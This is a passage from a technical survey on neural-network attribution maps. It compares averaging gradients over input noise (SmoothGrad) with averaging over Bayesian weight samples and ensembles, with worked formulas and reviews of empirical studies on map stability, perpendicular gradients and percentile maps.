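$$\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\ell^2}\right)^{-d/2}\exp\left(-\frac{\|x - x_n\|^2}{2(\ell^2 + \sigma^2)}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The bump gets wider and lower.

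Suppose there is one feature, with $\ell = 1$, and a single training point with the value 1 at $x = 0$, measured almost without error. Then $m(x) = e^{-x^2/2}$. At $x = 1$, the average slope over the posterior is −0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.80, so about 22% of the sampled functions slope upwards there. Averaging the slope of the posterior mean over input noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ gives −0.48. Input noise flattens the bump in $m$, whereas posterior averaging leaves $m$ unchanged and also shows that the slopes of plausible functions differ in sign.

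Exact answers can be used to check approximations. On a wine-quality dataset with 11 chemical measurements, Butler and colleagues replaced the exact process with a popular approximation built from a limited number of random sine and cosine waves. As they added waves, the distribution of scores for alcohol moved closer to the exact one, but some bias often remained.

### One ReLU unit

Now let $f(x) = \max(0, w \cdot x)$. The gradient is $w$ when $w \cdot x$ is positive and zero when it is negative.

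With input noise, $w \cdot (x + \varepsilon)$ is Gaussian with mean $w \cdot x$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|$. The unit is active with probability $\Phi(w \cdot x/(\sigma\|w\|))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Every active copy has the same gradient, $w$, so the expected map is

$$w\,\Phi\left(\frac{w \cdot x}{\sigma\|w\|}\right).$$

Input noise can shrink this map but can't turn it.

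With weight samples, $w \sim \mathcal N(\mu, \Sigma)$, the unit's total input $a = w \cdot x$ has mean $m = \mu \cdot x$ and variance $s^2 = x^\top\Sigma x$. Here the weights and the unit's activity are related. To separate them, write

$$w = \mu + \frac{\Sigma x}{s^2}(a - m) + r.$$

The remainder $r$ has mean zero and is independent of $a$, so it drops out of the average. Among the other terms, $\mu$ contributes $\mu$ times the probability that $a$ is positive. The average of $a - m$, counting inactive samples as zero, is $s\,\varphi(m/s)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Therefore

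$$\mathbb E[\nabla f] = \mu\,\Phi\left(\frac{m}{s}\right) + \frac{\Sigma x}{s}\,\varphi\left(\frac{m}{s}\right).$$

The exchange rule provides a check, since this map should equal the gradient of the mean function. Jankowiak (2018), in *Closed Form Variational Objectives For Bayesian Neural Networks*, gives a mean function for ReLU units with Gaussian weights that simplifies to

$$\bar f(x) = m\,\Phi(m/s) + s\,\varphi(m/s).$$

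Its derivatives with respect to $m$ and $s$ are $\Phi(m/s)$ and $\varphi(m/s)$. Since $\nabla m = \mu$ and $\nabla s = \Sigma x/s$, the chain rule reproduces the average map.

The same formula gives the blurred function for input noise, with $m = w \cdot x$ and $s = \sigma\|w\|$. Here $s$ doesn't depend on $x$, so the second term of the gradient vanishes. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) credits Frey and Hinton (1999) with first reporting the formula for neural networks. In *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, Thompson and McCrory (2026) compared the formula with simulations on networks with 12 hidden units that estimate battery health. The typical gap between the formula's mean output and the simulated one fell from 0.0022 with 1,000 samples to 0.00007 with a million.

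With $\mu = (1, 0)$ and $x = (1, 2)$ as before, and $\Sigma = 0.25\,I$, we get $m = 1$ and $s = 1.118$. Input noise with $\sigma = 1.118$, applied with the trained weights fixed at (1, 0), gives the same mean and spread, so the unit is active 81% of the time under both methods. The second column of maps shows the same calculation for an input ten times longer, with the same noise settings.

| Method | Map at (1, 2) | Map at (10, 20) |
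|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Input noise | (0.81, 0) | (1.00, 0) |
| Weight samples | (0.87, 0.12) | (0.87, 0.12) |

The second feature has a mean weight of zero, yet weight sampling gives it a score of 0.12, because the ReLU removes the contribution of inactive samples, whose second weights are negative on average. For example, the samples (1, 0.6) and (1, −0.6) are equally likely. The first gives a total input of 2.2, so the unit is active and contributes 0.6 to the second feature's score. The second gives −0.2, so the unit is inactive and contributes nothing. Over all samples, the average weights are (1.07, 0.15), tilted towards $x$, when the unit is active and (0.68, −0.64) when it is inactive.

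The tilt depends on how the input is coded. Shifting the second feature so that the value 2 becomes 0 doesn't change the function the trained unit computes, because its weight on that feature is zero. But with the same noise on the weights, the second feature's score falls from 0.12 to 0. Averaging over independent weight noise therefore makes the map sensitive to such shifts, unlike plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps, though a posterior recomputed for the new coding, including the bias, could remove that sensitivity.

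### How far the duality holds

In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov and colleagues expected weight noise to improve attribution maps, as SmoothGrad's input noise does, because of a "dual relationship" between perturbing the input and perturbing the decision boundary. For one ReLU unit, the boundary is the line where $w \cdot x = 0$. Input noise can switch an active unit off by moving the input across this line, and weight noise can do the same by moving the line across the input.

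For outputs, the relationship is exact. Feng, Zhang and Tu (2022), in *Activity-weight duality in feed forward neural networks reveals two co-determinants for generalization*, proved that a change in the weights of a fully connected layer can reproduce the effect of any change in its (non-zero) input. For one unit, the smallest weight change equivalent to adding $\varepsilon$ to the input is

$$\delta = \frac{w \cdot \varepsilon}{\|x\|^2}\,x,$$

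because $(w + \delta) \cdot x = w \cdot (x + \varepsilon)$. Feng and colleagues used this to study why some trained networks generalise better than others, and did not apply it to attribution maps.

The relationship fails for maps even when the outputs match draw by draw. With $w = (1, 0)$ and $x = (1, 2)$, the input noise $\varepsilon = (-0.5, 0)$ corresponds to the weight change $\delta = (-0.1, -0.2)$. Both give an output of 0.5, but the gradient is (1, 0) for the noisy input and (0.9, −0.2) for the changed weights. When every draw of input noise at $\sigma = 1.118$ is paired with its equivalent weight change, the average maps are again (0.81, 0) for input noise and (0.87, 0.12) for weight changes.

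NoiseGrad leaves zero weights at zero, so the second feature would score zero in this example. But the weight-noise and input-noise maps still differ in direction when both weights are non-zero. For trained weights (1, −0.4), the same input and 30% weight noise, the average map is (0.78, −0.25). Input noise with the same probability of activity gives (0.70, −0.28).

The NoiseGrad paper also shows this difference in an experiment where Bykov and colleagues trained a small network on points in a plane and plotted its gradients across a grid. Where the plain gradient was constant, SmoothGrad's maps were constant too, but NoiseGrad's varied slightly from point to point. The table suggests one reason. Far from the boundary, input noise of a fixed size rarely switches the unit off, so the averaged map stays close to $w$. The effect of weight noise grows with the length of the input, so moving ten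 times further out along the same line doesn't make the unit any more likely to stay active.

For a single unit with many inputs, though, the duality is nearly right. If every weight has independent noise with the same standard deviation, the tilt is never longer than 0.4 times that standard deviation. A 3-by-3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights. If they are of similar size and the noise has a standard deviation of 20% of that size, the tilt is at most 1.5% as long as the filter's weight vector. The tilt could be relatively larger when summed over many units, because the tilts all lie along $x$ while the units' weight vectors may largely cancel.

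### A whole first layer

A layer has many units, so it also matters whether the noise disturbs them together. Let the rows of $W$ be the units' weights. Input noise changes their total inputs by $W\varepsilon$, which has covariance

$$\operatorname{Cov}(W\varepsilon) = \sigma^2 W W^\top.$$

Units with similar weights rise and fall together. If the layer has more units than inputs, the noise can't move all of them independently.

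Independent weight noise can. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, used the fact that independent Gaussian noise on the weights gives every unit its own independent Gaussian disturbance. If each weight has variance $v$, the covariance for a given input is $v\|x\|^2 I$. The two kinds of noise match only if

$$\sigma^2 W W^\top = v\,\|x\|^2 I,$$

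which requires all the units' weight vectors to be at right angles and equally long. Trained layers generally don't satisfy this. Kingma and colleagues also show what weight noise must look like to imitate multiplicative noise on a layer's inputs: each input feature has one random factor, shared by all the weights that read it.

In a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, these correlations affect how much the individual maps vary but not their signed average, because each unit's contribution to the average depends only on its own noise. For example, suppose two units have the same trained weights, (1, 0), and the output is the first unit's activation minus the second's. The trained network then outputs zero everywhere. Input noise changes both units' activations identically, so every noisy copy has the map (0, 0). Independent weight noise changes the two units differently, so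 the individual maps vary, though their average is still (0, 0).

Adding a second ReLU layer also changes the average over weight samples. The output becomes $\max(0, h_1 - h_2)$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two activations. The trained network still outputs zero everywhere, and averaging over input noise still gives (0, 0). With weight variance 0.25, the average over weight samples at (1, 2) is about (0.23, 0.15). This map correctly describes the mean function, which is positive wherever the sampled networks' outputs differ, even though the trained network's output doesn't depend on its input.

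Independent noise partly causes that result. If the two units must cancel to fit the training data, $h_1 - h_2$ would stay close to zero or below in samples from the exact posterior on inputs like the training data, and the scores on those inputs could be much smaller.

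## What each average removes in trained networks

Exact formulas describe what each average does to a map in small models, but the evidence for trained image classifiers comes from experiments and from theorems about idealised networks.

### Variation between training runs

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much a map depends on randomness in training. They trained 30 copies of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and the random order of the training images. All reached accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%.

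For each test image, Woerl and colleagues computed the mean map $\mu$ over the 30 networks and the standard deviation $s_i$ of each pixel's score. Their signal-to-noise ratio compares the lengths of the two:

$$r = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|s\|}.$$

For plain gradient maps of the class scores, $r$ averaged 0.59, so a typical network's map differed from the mean map $\mu$ by 1.7 times the length of $\mu$. If the maps vary independently around $\mu$, the cosine similarity between two networks' maps is about $r^2/(1+r^2)$, or 0.26, where unrelated maps score 0 and identical maps score 1.

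The maps differed in broad structure as well as fine grain. In hand-picked examples, such as a photograph of a golf ball, two networks' maps highlighted areas that barely overlapped, even though the networks had nearly the same accuracy.

More elaborate attribution methods, such as DeepLIFT and SHAP, also varied. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, and SHAP divides the output among features using a rule from game theory. The table gives the ratios for ResNet18 on Imagenette and CIFAR-10.

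| Method | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Integrated Gradients averaged over input noise | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| SHAP | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| LIME | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.59 | 2.36 |

Grad-CAM's lead is probably smaller than it looks, because the method normally discards negative values, and maps without negative values have a large mean even when they have nothing in common. For example, independent random scores between 0 and 1 would have a ratio of 1.7. SHAP's ratios are not far above 0.18, roughly what 30 unrelated maps with positive and negative scores would have.

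Adding input noise to Integrated Gradients hardly changed the ratio, so a map can look clean and still depend heavily on the training run. The ratio rose slightly on CIFAR-10 and fell slightly on Imagenette, but neither change means much because Woerl and colleagues used only 50 images for the noisy version.

The starting weights explain only part of the variation. When every network began from the same weights and only the other random choices in training differed, the ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83, which means the variance relative to the signal fell by roughly 30%. The remaining variation came from training itself. In another experiment, on small images of clothing, wider networks had steadier maps, while extra layers, ReLUs and max-pooling all made the maps vary more.

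As a remedy, Woerl and colleagues propose averaging the maps of separately trained networks, which amounts to using a deep ensemble as the sampler. Averaging $n$ independent maps multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt n$, so 30 networks improve it about 5.5-fold and 50 networks about 7-fold. For plain gradients on Imagenette, 30 networks raise the ratio from 0.59 to 3.2. Two averages, each from its own set of 30 networks, would have a similarity of about 0.91.

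### Gradients perpendicular to the data

One source of this variation is that the training data leave much of the gradient undetermined. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and natural images are thought to lie on or near a thin surface within the space of all possible images. The gradient at a point on this surface splits into two parts,

$$\nabla f = \nabla^{\parallel} f + \nabla^{\perp} f,$$

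one along the surface and one perpendicular to it. The data constrain how the output changes from one natural image to another, which depends on the first part. They do not directly constrain the second.

In the earlier example with two equal features, the surface is the line $x_1 = x_2$. The network $2x_1$ has the map (2, 0), which is (1, 1) along the line plus (1, −1) perpendicular to it. The network $2x_2$ has the map (0, 2), which is (1, 1) plus (−1, 1). The two networks have the same output at every point on the line, so the data can't distinguish them, but the perpendicular parts of their maps are opposite.

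In trained networks, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data surface can be large. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, used a generator to draw digits from ten underlying numbers, so they knew exactly which ten-dimensional surface the digits lay on in the space of 1,024 pixels. They trained a classifier that got more than 99% of test digits right. The part of its gradient along the surface averaged 0.31 times the length of the whole gradient, compared with 0.1 for a random direction. Because the squared lengths of the two parts add up to that of the whole, roughly 90% of the gradient's squared length was perpendicular to the surface.

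### The cancellation theorem

Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021), in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, argue that posterior averaging removes the perpendicular part. Their theorem concerns an infinitely wide Bayesian network with unlimited training data, full convergence and an uninformative prior, meaning one that favours no weights over others. For any input $x$ on the data surface,

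$$\mathbb E_{W \sim p(W \mid D)}\big[\nabla^{\perp} f_W(x)\big] = 0.$$

The argument has four steps:

1. With unlimited width and data, every fully trained network matches the true function everywhere on the surface. All posterior samples therefore have the same gradient along it.
2. Take one sample with perpendicular gradient $v$ at $x$. There is a smooth function that equals this network everywhere on the surface but has perpendicular gradient $-v$ at $x$.
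3. An infinitely wide network can represent that function, so some weights $W'$ produce it.
4. $W$ and $W'$ fit the data equally well and the prior does not favour either, so they have equal posterior density. Their perpendicular gradients cancel in the average.

The argument adapts a result on adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input chosen to cause a wrong answer. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) applies the same pairing to the loss gradient. A fully trained network has zero loss everywhere on the surface, so its loss gradient has no part along the surface. If the perpendicular part also averages to zero, the averaged gradient is zero and gives an attacker no direction to follow.

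Step 4 is incomplete because, even if every network has a mirror image, the average cancels only if the weights that give $v$ and the weights that give $-v$ have equal total probability. Equal density at paired points doesn't guarantee this, because one set of weights may fill more volume than the other. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), by much the same group, describes the 2020 averaging claim as a conjecture and points out that it fails for arbitrary distributions over weights.

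Bortolussi and colleagues then proved a narrower version. With Gaussian priors, an infinitely wide network behaves like a Gaussian process, whose posterior mean is a weighted sum of the bumps $k(x, x_n)$. For the common kernel with width $\ell$, the gradient of each bump is

$$\nabla_x k(x, x_n) = -\frac{x - x_n}{\ell^2}\,k(x, x_n),$$

which points along the line between $x$ and a training input. If all the data lie in a flat subspace, so does every such line, and the gradient of the mean has no perpendicular part. A similar calculation covers the kernels of common network types. This proof needs neither unlimited data nor an uninformative prior.

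On a curved surface, the lines between data points leave the surface, so the cancellation is only approximate. It should still be nearly exact where nearby training points dominate the prediction and the surface is nearly flat over that distance. Even on a flat surface, individual samples keep their perpendicular gradients, which cancel only in the average, so the theorem doesn't cover averages of gradient magnitudes like BayesGrad's.

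Real networks violate most of the 2021 assumptions. Their width and data are finite, they do not fit the true function perfectly, and their weights are sampled from an approximate posterior. The approximation matters because the cancellation requires samples with opposite perpendicular gradients. NoiseGrad samples centred on the weights (2, 0) average to (2, 0), which keeps the whole perpendicular part. Carbone and colleagues made a similar point in 2020 about bootstrapping, which trains each network on a random resample of the data. Resampling adds variety along the surface but not perpendicular to it.

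Deep ensembles do better in the two-feature example. Without weight decay, the difference between the two weights keeps its random starting value, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. The perpendicular parts therefore cancel when averaged over many random starts, even without a specified posterior.

### Tests of the cancellation

The most direct test uses almost the same setting as the two-feature example. Bortolussi and colleagues placed their data on the line $x_1 = x_2$ in a plane and trained networks with one hidden layer to fit a quadratic function. They measured gradients at 70 points on the line. With 16 hidden units, the gradient perpendicular to the line had a mean size of 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.06 for the average over HMC samples. With 512 units, the figures were 0.12 and 0.01. The gradient along the line stayed at about 1.5 for the ordinary networks and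 1.2 for the HMC averages.

Bortolussi and colleagues computed those HMC figures assuming label noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. When they assumed 0.1 instead, the perpendicular gradient at 512 units was 0.05, still less than half that of the ordinary network. They did not test an average over ordinary networks with different random starts, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the posterior rather than from averaging alone.

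The evidence from images is weaker. In 2020, Carbone and colleagues trained Bayesian networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). For 1,000 test images from each dataset, they averaged the loss gradients over weight samples, and the averages settled near zero by about 100 samples. A network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) reportedly kept 97% accuracy on MNIST under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss.

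*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) traced this robustness to errors in the code. The class scores were so large that the computed gradients were exactly zero for many samples, and the code converted scores to probabilities twice. The attack also used the average of the samples' loss gradients, which is weaker than using the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. After Feng and colleagues corrected these problems, accuracy under PGD fell to 2.19% for HMC, and from a reported 93.8% to 0.07% for variational inference.

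The shrinking averages from 2020 are poor evidence that cancellation happens in image networks, because gradients that a computer rounds to zero look the same as gradients that cancel. Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theory itself.

In the 2021 paper, Carbone and colleagues tested attribution maps directly by attacking 500 test images per dataset and computing LRP maps before and after each attack. Their robustness score is the share of the top $k$% of pixels, by absolute relevance, that the two maps have in common. They averaged over 10, 50 or 100 posterior samples from HMC or variational inference.

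On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the Bayesian maps were considerably more stable than those of ordinary networks, and more stable than those of networks trained to resist attacks. In one MNIST example, the score for the top 30% of pixels was 0.46 for an ordinary network and 0.68 for the Bayesian average. Two unrelated maps would score about 0.30, so the Bayesian map had more than twice as much overlap beyond chance as the ordinary network's map. The improvement on CIFAR-10 was modest, which Carbone and colleagues attribute to the theorem's conditions probably not holding there.

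These scores are open to the same doubts as the earlier attacks. The 2021 attacks also followed the average loss gradient, and if they were weak, they would have left the image, and therefore the map, almost unchanged. However, the Bayesian maps were also more stable under attacks that targeted the map instead of the prediction. Stability is only indirect evidence of cancellation, because any averaging over different networks tends to steady a map. Several tests also used LRP rules that do not reduce to gradients, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

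### Why input noise does not cancel them

Suppose that near $x$ a single network has the form

$$f(x) = g(x^{\parallel}) + v \cdot x^{\perp},$$

where $x^{\parallel}$ and $x^{\perp}$ are the parts of the input along the surface and perpendicular to it. Every noisy copy of $x$ has the same perpendicular gradient, $v$, so the average is also $v$. Neither more copies nor stronger noise changes this, which is why SmoothGrad leaves the map (2, 0) as it is in the two-feature example. The opposite gradient that would cancel the perpendicular part belongs to a different network, and input noise never changes the weights.

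Averaging over input noise can reduce perpendicular gradients that fluctuate, especially those that fluctuate quickly. With $\sigma = 0.1$, it shrinks an oscillation that repeats every 0.2 units to less than 1% of its original amplitude, while an oscillation that repeats every 2 units keeps 95%.

Trained networks seem to have some of both kinds of perpendicular gradient. Bordt and colleagues compared how much of each map lay along the data surface on six image datasets. SmoothGrad maps had a larger share along the surface than plain gradient maps on at least five of them, but little or no advantage on the smallest digit images. On handwritten letters, chest X-rays and retinal photographs, SmoothGrad had the largest share of the four methods tested. Input noise therefore removes part of the perpendicular gradient in practice, though it can't remove the constant part.

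Averaging over weights instead removes the parts of the gradient on which the sampled networks disagree, whether or not those parts fluctuate across nearby inputs, but it keeps any fluctuation that all the networks share.

### Stability and fidelity under input noise

Input noise can still bring the maps of different networks closer together. The formula that computes SmoothGrad from function values shows how. For two networks $f$ and $h$, the difference between their smoothed maps is

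$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) - \nabla h_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E_\varepsilon\big[\varepsilon\,\big(f(x+\varepsilon) - h(x+\varepsilon)\big)\big].$$

If two networks' outputs differ by a root mean square of $\delta$ over the noisy copies of $x$, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their smoothed maps differ by at most $\delta/\sigma$ in length. Networks with similar outputs around $x$ therefore have similar smoothed maps, even if their raw gradients differ greatly.

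Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, used this kind of argument to bound how much a map changes when one training example changes. Their bound for SmoothGrad equals their bound for the plain gradient times a factor proportional to

$$\sigma^{-1/(1+\beta c)},$$

where $\beta$ measures how quickly the gradient of the training loss can change and $c$ sets the size of the training steps. The bound tightens towards zero as the noise grows, though for small $\sigma$ it can be looser than the bound for the plain gradient.

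There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, the networks must agree on the noisy copies, not just on real images. If their perpendicular gradients differ by a constant $v$, their outputs on noisy copies differ by about $\|v\|\sigma$, and the limit $\delta/\sigma$ is then $\|v\|$ at every noise level. Second, strong noise shrinks the map. If the outputs never exceed $F$ in size, the smoothed map has length at most $F/\sigma$, so two maps can be close together just because both are small.

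Ye and Farnia split a training set in two, trained a network on each part and measured the distance between the two networks' maps of the same test image. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance fell steadily as the noise increased. Shrinking maps would also reduce this distance, so a second set of measurements is more informative. For 512 ImageNet test images, Ye and Farnia compared plain gradient maps with maps averaged over 100 copies of each image with 15% noise. They measured structural similarity, which compares local patterns in two pictures and equals 1 when the pictures are identical. They also measured the overlap between the 500 highest-scoring pixels of each map, defined as the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either set.

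| Difference between the two networks | Similarity, plain → smoothed | Overlap, plain → smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Training images (both ResNet50) | 0.163 → 0.227 | 0.061 → 0.122 |
| Training recipe (both ResNet50) | 0.150 → 0.179 | 0.050 → 0.092 |
| Architecture (ResNet50 and Swin-T) | 0.095 → 0.140 | 0.025 → 0.068 |
| Architecture (Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T) | 0.201 → 0.201 | 0.047 → 0.100 |

The overlap roughly doubled in most rows, and it doesn't depend on the scale of the maps, so the gain in stability is real. The gain is still limited, because an overlap of 0.122 means that the two networks share only about 109 of their top 500 pixels, compared with about 57 without noise and about 5 by chance.

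This improvement seems to conflict with the results of Woerl and colleagues, who found almost no benefit from adding input noise to Integrated Gradients, but the two studies used different measures. In Ye and Farnia's test with different training images, the overlap for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.085 to 0.163. That overlap depends only on which pixels score highest, whereas Woerl and colleagues counted variation in every pixel's score. Input noise may steady the choice of top pixels more than the scores themselves. That would fit Murphy and Shrestha's finding that SmoothGrad helps to find the pixels that matter but not to tell whether they raise or lower the output.

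The cost is a greater distance from the original map. If the gradient of $f$ changes at a rate of at most $\Lambda$, then

$$\|\nabla f_\sigma(x) - \nabla f(x)\| \le \Lambda\,\mathbb E\|\varepsilon\| \le \Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt m,$$

where $m$ is the number of input features. Ye and Farnia derive a bound of this form, with $\Lambda$ computed from the sizes of the weight matrices, and call the distance the fidelity error. In their experiments it grew consistently with the noise.

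The bound allows the fidelity error to grow in proportion to $\sigma$, but the error need not grow, and a linear network has none at any noise level. The bound also fails near the borders between a ReLU network's linear regions, where the gradient jumps and even tiny noise can change the map by a fixed amount. Fidelity here means closeness to the plain gradient map, not faithfulness to what the network does when pixels change. In Murphy and Shrestha's pixel-removal test, SmoothGrad did far better than the plain gradient.

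Averaging the maps of $n$ independently trained networks divides the variance across training runs by $n$ and leaves the expected map unchanged. Averaging over input noise also reduces this variance, but it does so by changing the expected map.

### Which model the map explains

One objection to both methods is that someone who deploys a single network wants to know about that network, but the averaged map describes a different function. The map describes the blurred function $f_\sigma$ when averaging over input noise, and the mean function $\bar f$ when averaging over weight samples. If the base method breaks the exchange rule, the average over weight samples describes no definite function.

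Averaging over networks can hide a fault in the deployed one. Suppose a deployed horse classifier relies on a watermark, and its map gives the watermark a score of 5. Nine other networks with the same architecture and training data don't use the watermark, and their maps give it a score of 0. The average over all ten maps is 0.5, which understates the deployed network's reliance by a factor of ten.

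The objection does not apply when the deployed predictor is itself the posterior average. By the exchange rule, a signed average of gradients over the same weight samples and for the same output exactly equals the predictor's gradient, while a map from any single sample describes the wrong model. The same is true of SmoothGrad if the deployed system averages its outputs over noisy copies of each input, with the same noise.

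Another reply is that the user may not care about any particular network. Woerl and colleagues describe research in which the classifier is only an "auxiliary tool". A pathologist might train a network to predict from tissue images how a patient will respond to treatment, then use its maps to learn which visible features predict the response. The random start is irrelevant to that question, so averaging out its effect is an improvement. In the two-feature example, the average map (1, 1) correctly shows that both features are informative, while a single network's map of (2, 0) would lead the researcher to overlook one of them.

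Ye and Farnia make a similar distinction, arguing that discovering patterns in data requires stability, while finding the cause of a misclassification requires fidelity. But a stable map can still mislead a researcher. As Woerl and colleagues acknowledge, averaging over training runs does not remove the effects of the architecture and training settings. If every network learns to rely on the same watermark, the average map will highlight it too.

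The average over weights is the wrong tool for debugging. Suppose the deployed network is $2x_1$, and it receives an unusual input, (3, 1), where the two features differ. It outputs 6, while the mean function $x_1 + x_2$ gives 4. The network's own map, (2, 0), explains the high output by showing that the network uses only the first feature, which the average map, (1, 1), fails to show. SmoothGrad also gives (2, 0), because it keeps the deployed network's weights, but strong noise could hide a local fault in a less regular function.

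Whether an explanation should include the perpendicular part of the gradient also depends on its purpose. Bordt and colleagues hold that components unrelated to the structure of the data are not explanations, even if the model is highly sensitive to them. Removing these components loses little information about changes from one natural image to another. In the two-feature example, (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all give a rise of 0.2 in the output when both features rise by 0.1. But a faulty camera or an attacker can produce inputs that lie off the surface, where the perpendicular part of the gradient does affect the deployed network's output. Someone investigating a failure on such inputs needs the part of the map that posterior averaging is meant to remove.

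## Disagreement among the sampled networks

A mean map can show a pattern that appears in none of the individual maps. In the two-feature example, if half of the sampled networks have the map (2, 0) and half have (0, 2), the mean map, (1, 1), shows both features at half strength. The mean map would be the same if every sampled network computed $x_1 + x_2$, so a reader can't tell from it whether the networks agree.

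### Percentile maps

Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, addressed this by replacing the mean with percentiles. For each pixel $i$, one sorts its scores in the $M$ sampled maps, $r_{(1),i} \le \dots \le r_{(M),i}$, and takes the score at a chosen rank:

$$P_\alpha(x)_i = r_{(\lceil \alpha M \rceil),\,i}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.05$, a pixel has a positive score only if about 95% or more of the samples give it one. At $\alpha = 0.95$, a pixel needs high scores from only about 5% of the samples to get a high score. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* calls these two maps the Intersection and the Union.

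That paper also proposes a map called UAI+, which shows how many samples consider a pixel clearly relevant. It divides every score by the largest positive score found anywhere in the sampled maps, then counts the samples in which the pixel exceeds a small threshold, usually 0.05. (The printed formula gives the share of samples below the threshold, but the colour scale treats high values as important, so the displayed map must be the share above it.)

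Suppose ten samples give one pixel these rescaled scores: −0.10, −0.05, 0.00, 0.01, 0.04, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. The table compares this pixel with one that scores 0.30 in all ten maps.

| Summary | Pixel with split scores | Pixel with equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5th percentile (lowest of ten) | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| 25th percentile (third) | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 50th percentile (fifth) | 0.04 | 0.30 |
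| 75th percentile (eighth) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 95th percentile (highest) | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| UAI+ | 0.5 | 1 |

The means are equal, but the other summaries show that five networks use the first pixel and five hardly use it. The rescaling makes UAI+ sensitive to outliers. If a score elsewhere in the maps were ten times the previous maximum, the first pixel's scores would all shrink tenfold. Only three would still exceed 0.05, so the pixel's UAI+ value would fall from 0.5 to 0.3.

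In the 2020 preprint, Bykov and colleagues used dropout samples of a VGG-16 network that recognised a castle in a photograph. The ordinary LRP map gave positive scores to both the castle and a gas lamppost. Across the samples, the lamppost's score was negative at the 5th percentile and positive at the 95th, so its sign varied between the sampled networks. The castle's score was still positive at the 5th percentile.

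The same method strengthens the evidence that a classifier relies on watermarks to recognise horses, because the watermark was still prominent at the 5th percentile. However, every experiment in the preprint used dropout samples of a single trained network. Agreement among these samples makes it unlikely that the watermark's score is noise, but it doesn't show that a separately trained network would use the watermark too.

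Percentile maps also treat each pixel separately, so they lose information about which features go together. If half of the maps are (2, 0) and half are (0, 2), the mean map is (1, 1), the 5th percentile map is (0, 0) and the 95th is (2, 2). All three maps are the same if half are (2, 2) and half are (0, 0), even though each network uses only one feature in the first case and either both or neither in the second. Sarpong and Commey regard it as an open question whether an attribution should be a distribution, and what the distribution of a single feature's score would then mean. Researchers use such maps anyway. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026), for example, derives mean, variance and percentile maps for classifiers that detect faults in electricity supply.

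### Clusters of maps

Clustering keeps each map whole, so it can separate alternatives from features that go together. Bykov and colleagues adapted Spectral Relevance Analysis, a method originally designed to compare maps of many different images, to compare many networks' maps of one image:

1. Rescale each map to a common range and shrink it by averaging neighbouring pixels.
2. Link two maps if either is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the other.
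3. Compute the eigenvalues of $L = D - A$, where $A$ records the links and $D$ the number of links each map has. The number of zero eigenvalues is the number of groups with no links between them, and eigenvalues just above zero indicate groups with few links between them.
4. Choose the number of clusters from the point where the eigenvalues jump, and assign the maps to clusters.
5. Average the maps within each cluster, and report the cluster's share of the samples as its strength.

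For one picture of trousers, maps from a network with dropout fell into seven clusters. The 2021 preprint of *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* described these as patterns of the network's "main modes", meaning separate peaks of the posterior. The 2025 version no longer assumes that clusters correspond to posterior modes. (Its introduction and one caption still refer to modes.)

The retreat was justified because one posterior peak can produce several clusters. In the two-feature example, the exact posterior has a single peak at (1, 1), with maps spread along a line on both sides of it. A clustering algorithm set to find two groups would cut the line in the middle and return cluster averages of about (1.56, 0.44) and (0.44, 1.56). The most probable map lies between these averages, even though they look like two strategies.

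*Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* reports something similar in trained networks. The researchers sampled 100 networks per method, generated an image for each that strongly activated the "farm" output, and clustered the images. A Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation, which has only one peak by construction, gave two clusters. Dropout gave five to seven, depending on the dropout rate. The clusters largely matched the peaks of the approximation only for MultiSWAG, which fits a separate Gaussian around each of ten trained networks. This evidence is indirect because the researchers chose the number of clusters by hand and the generated images are not attribution maps.

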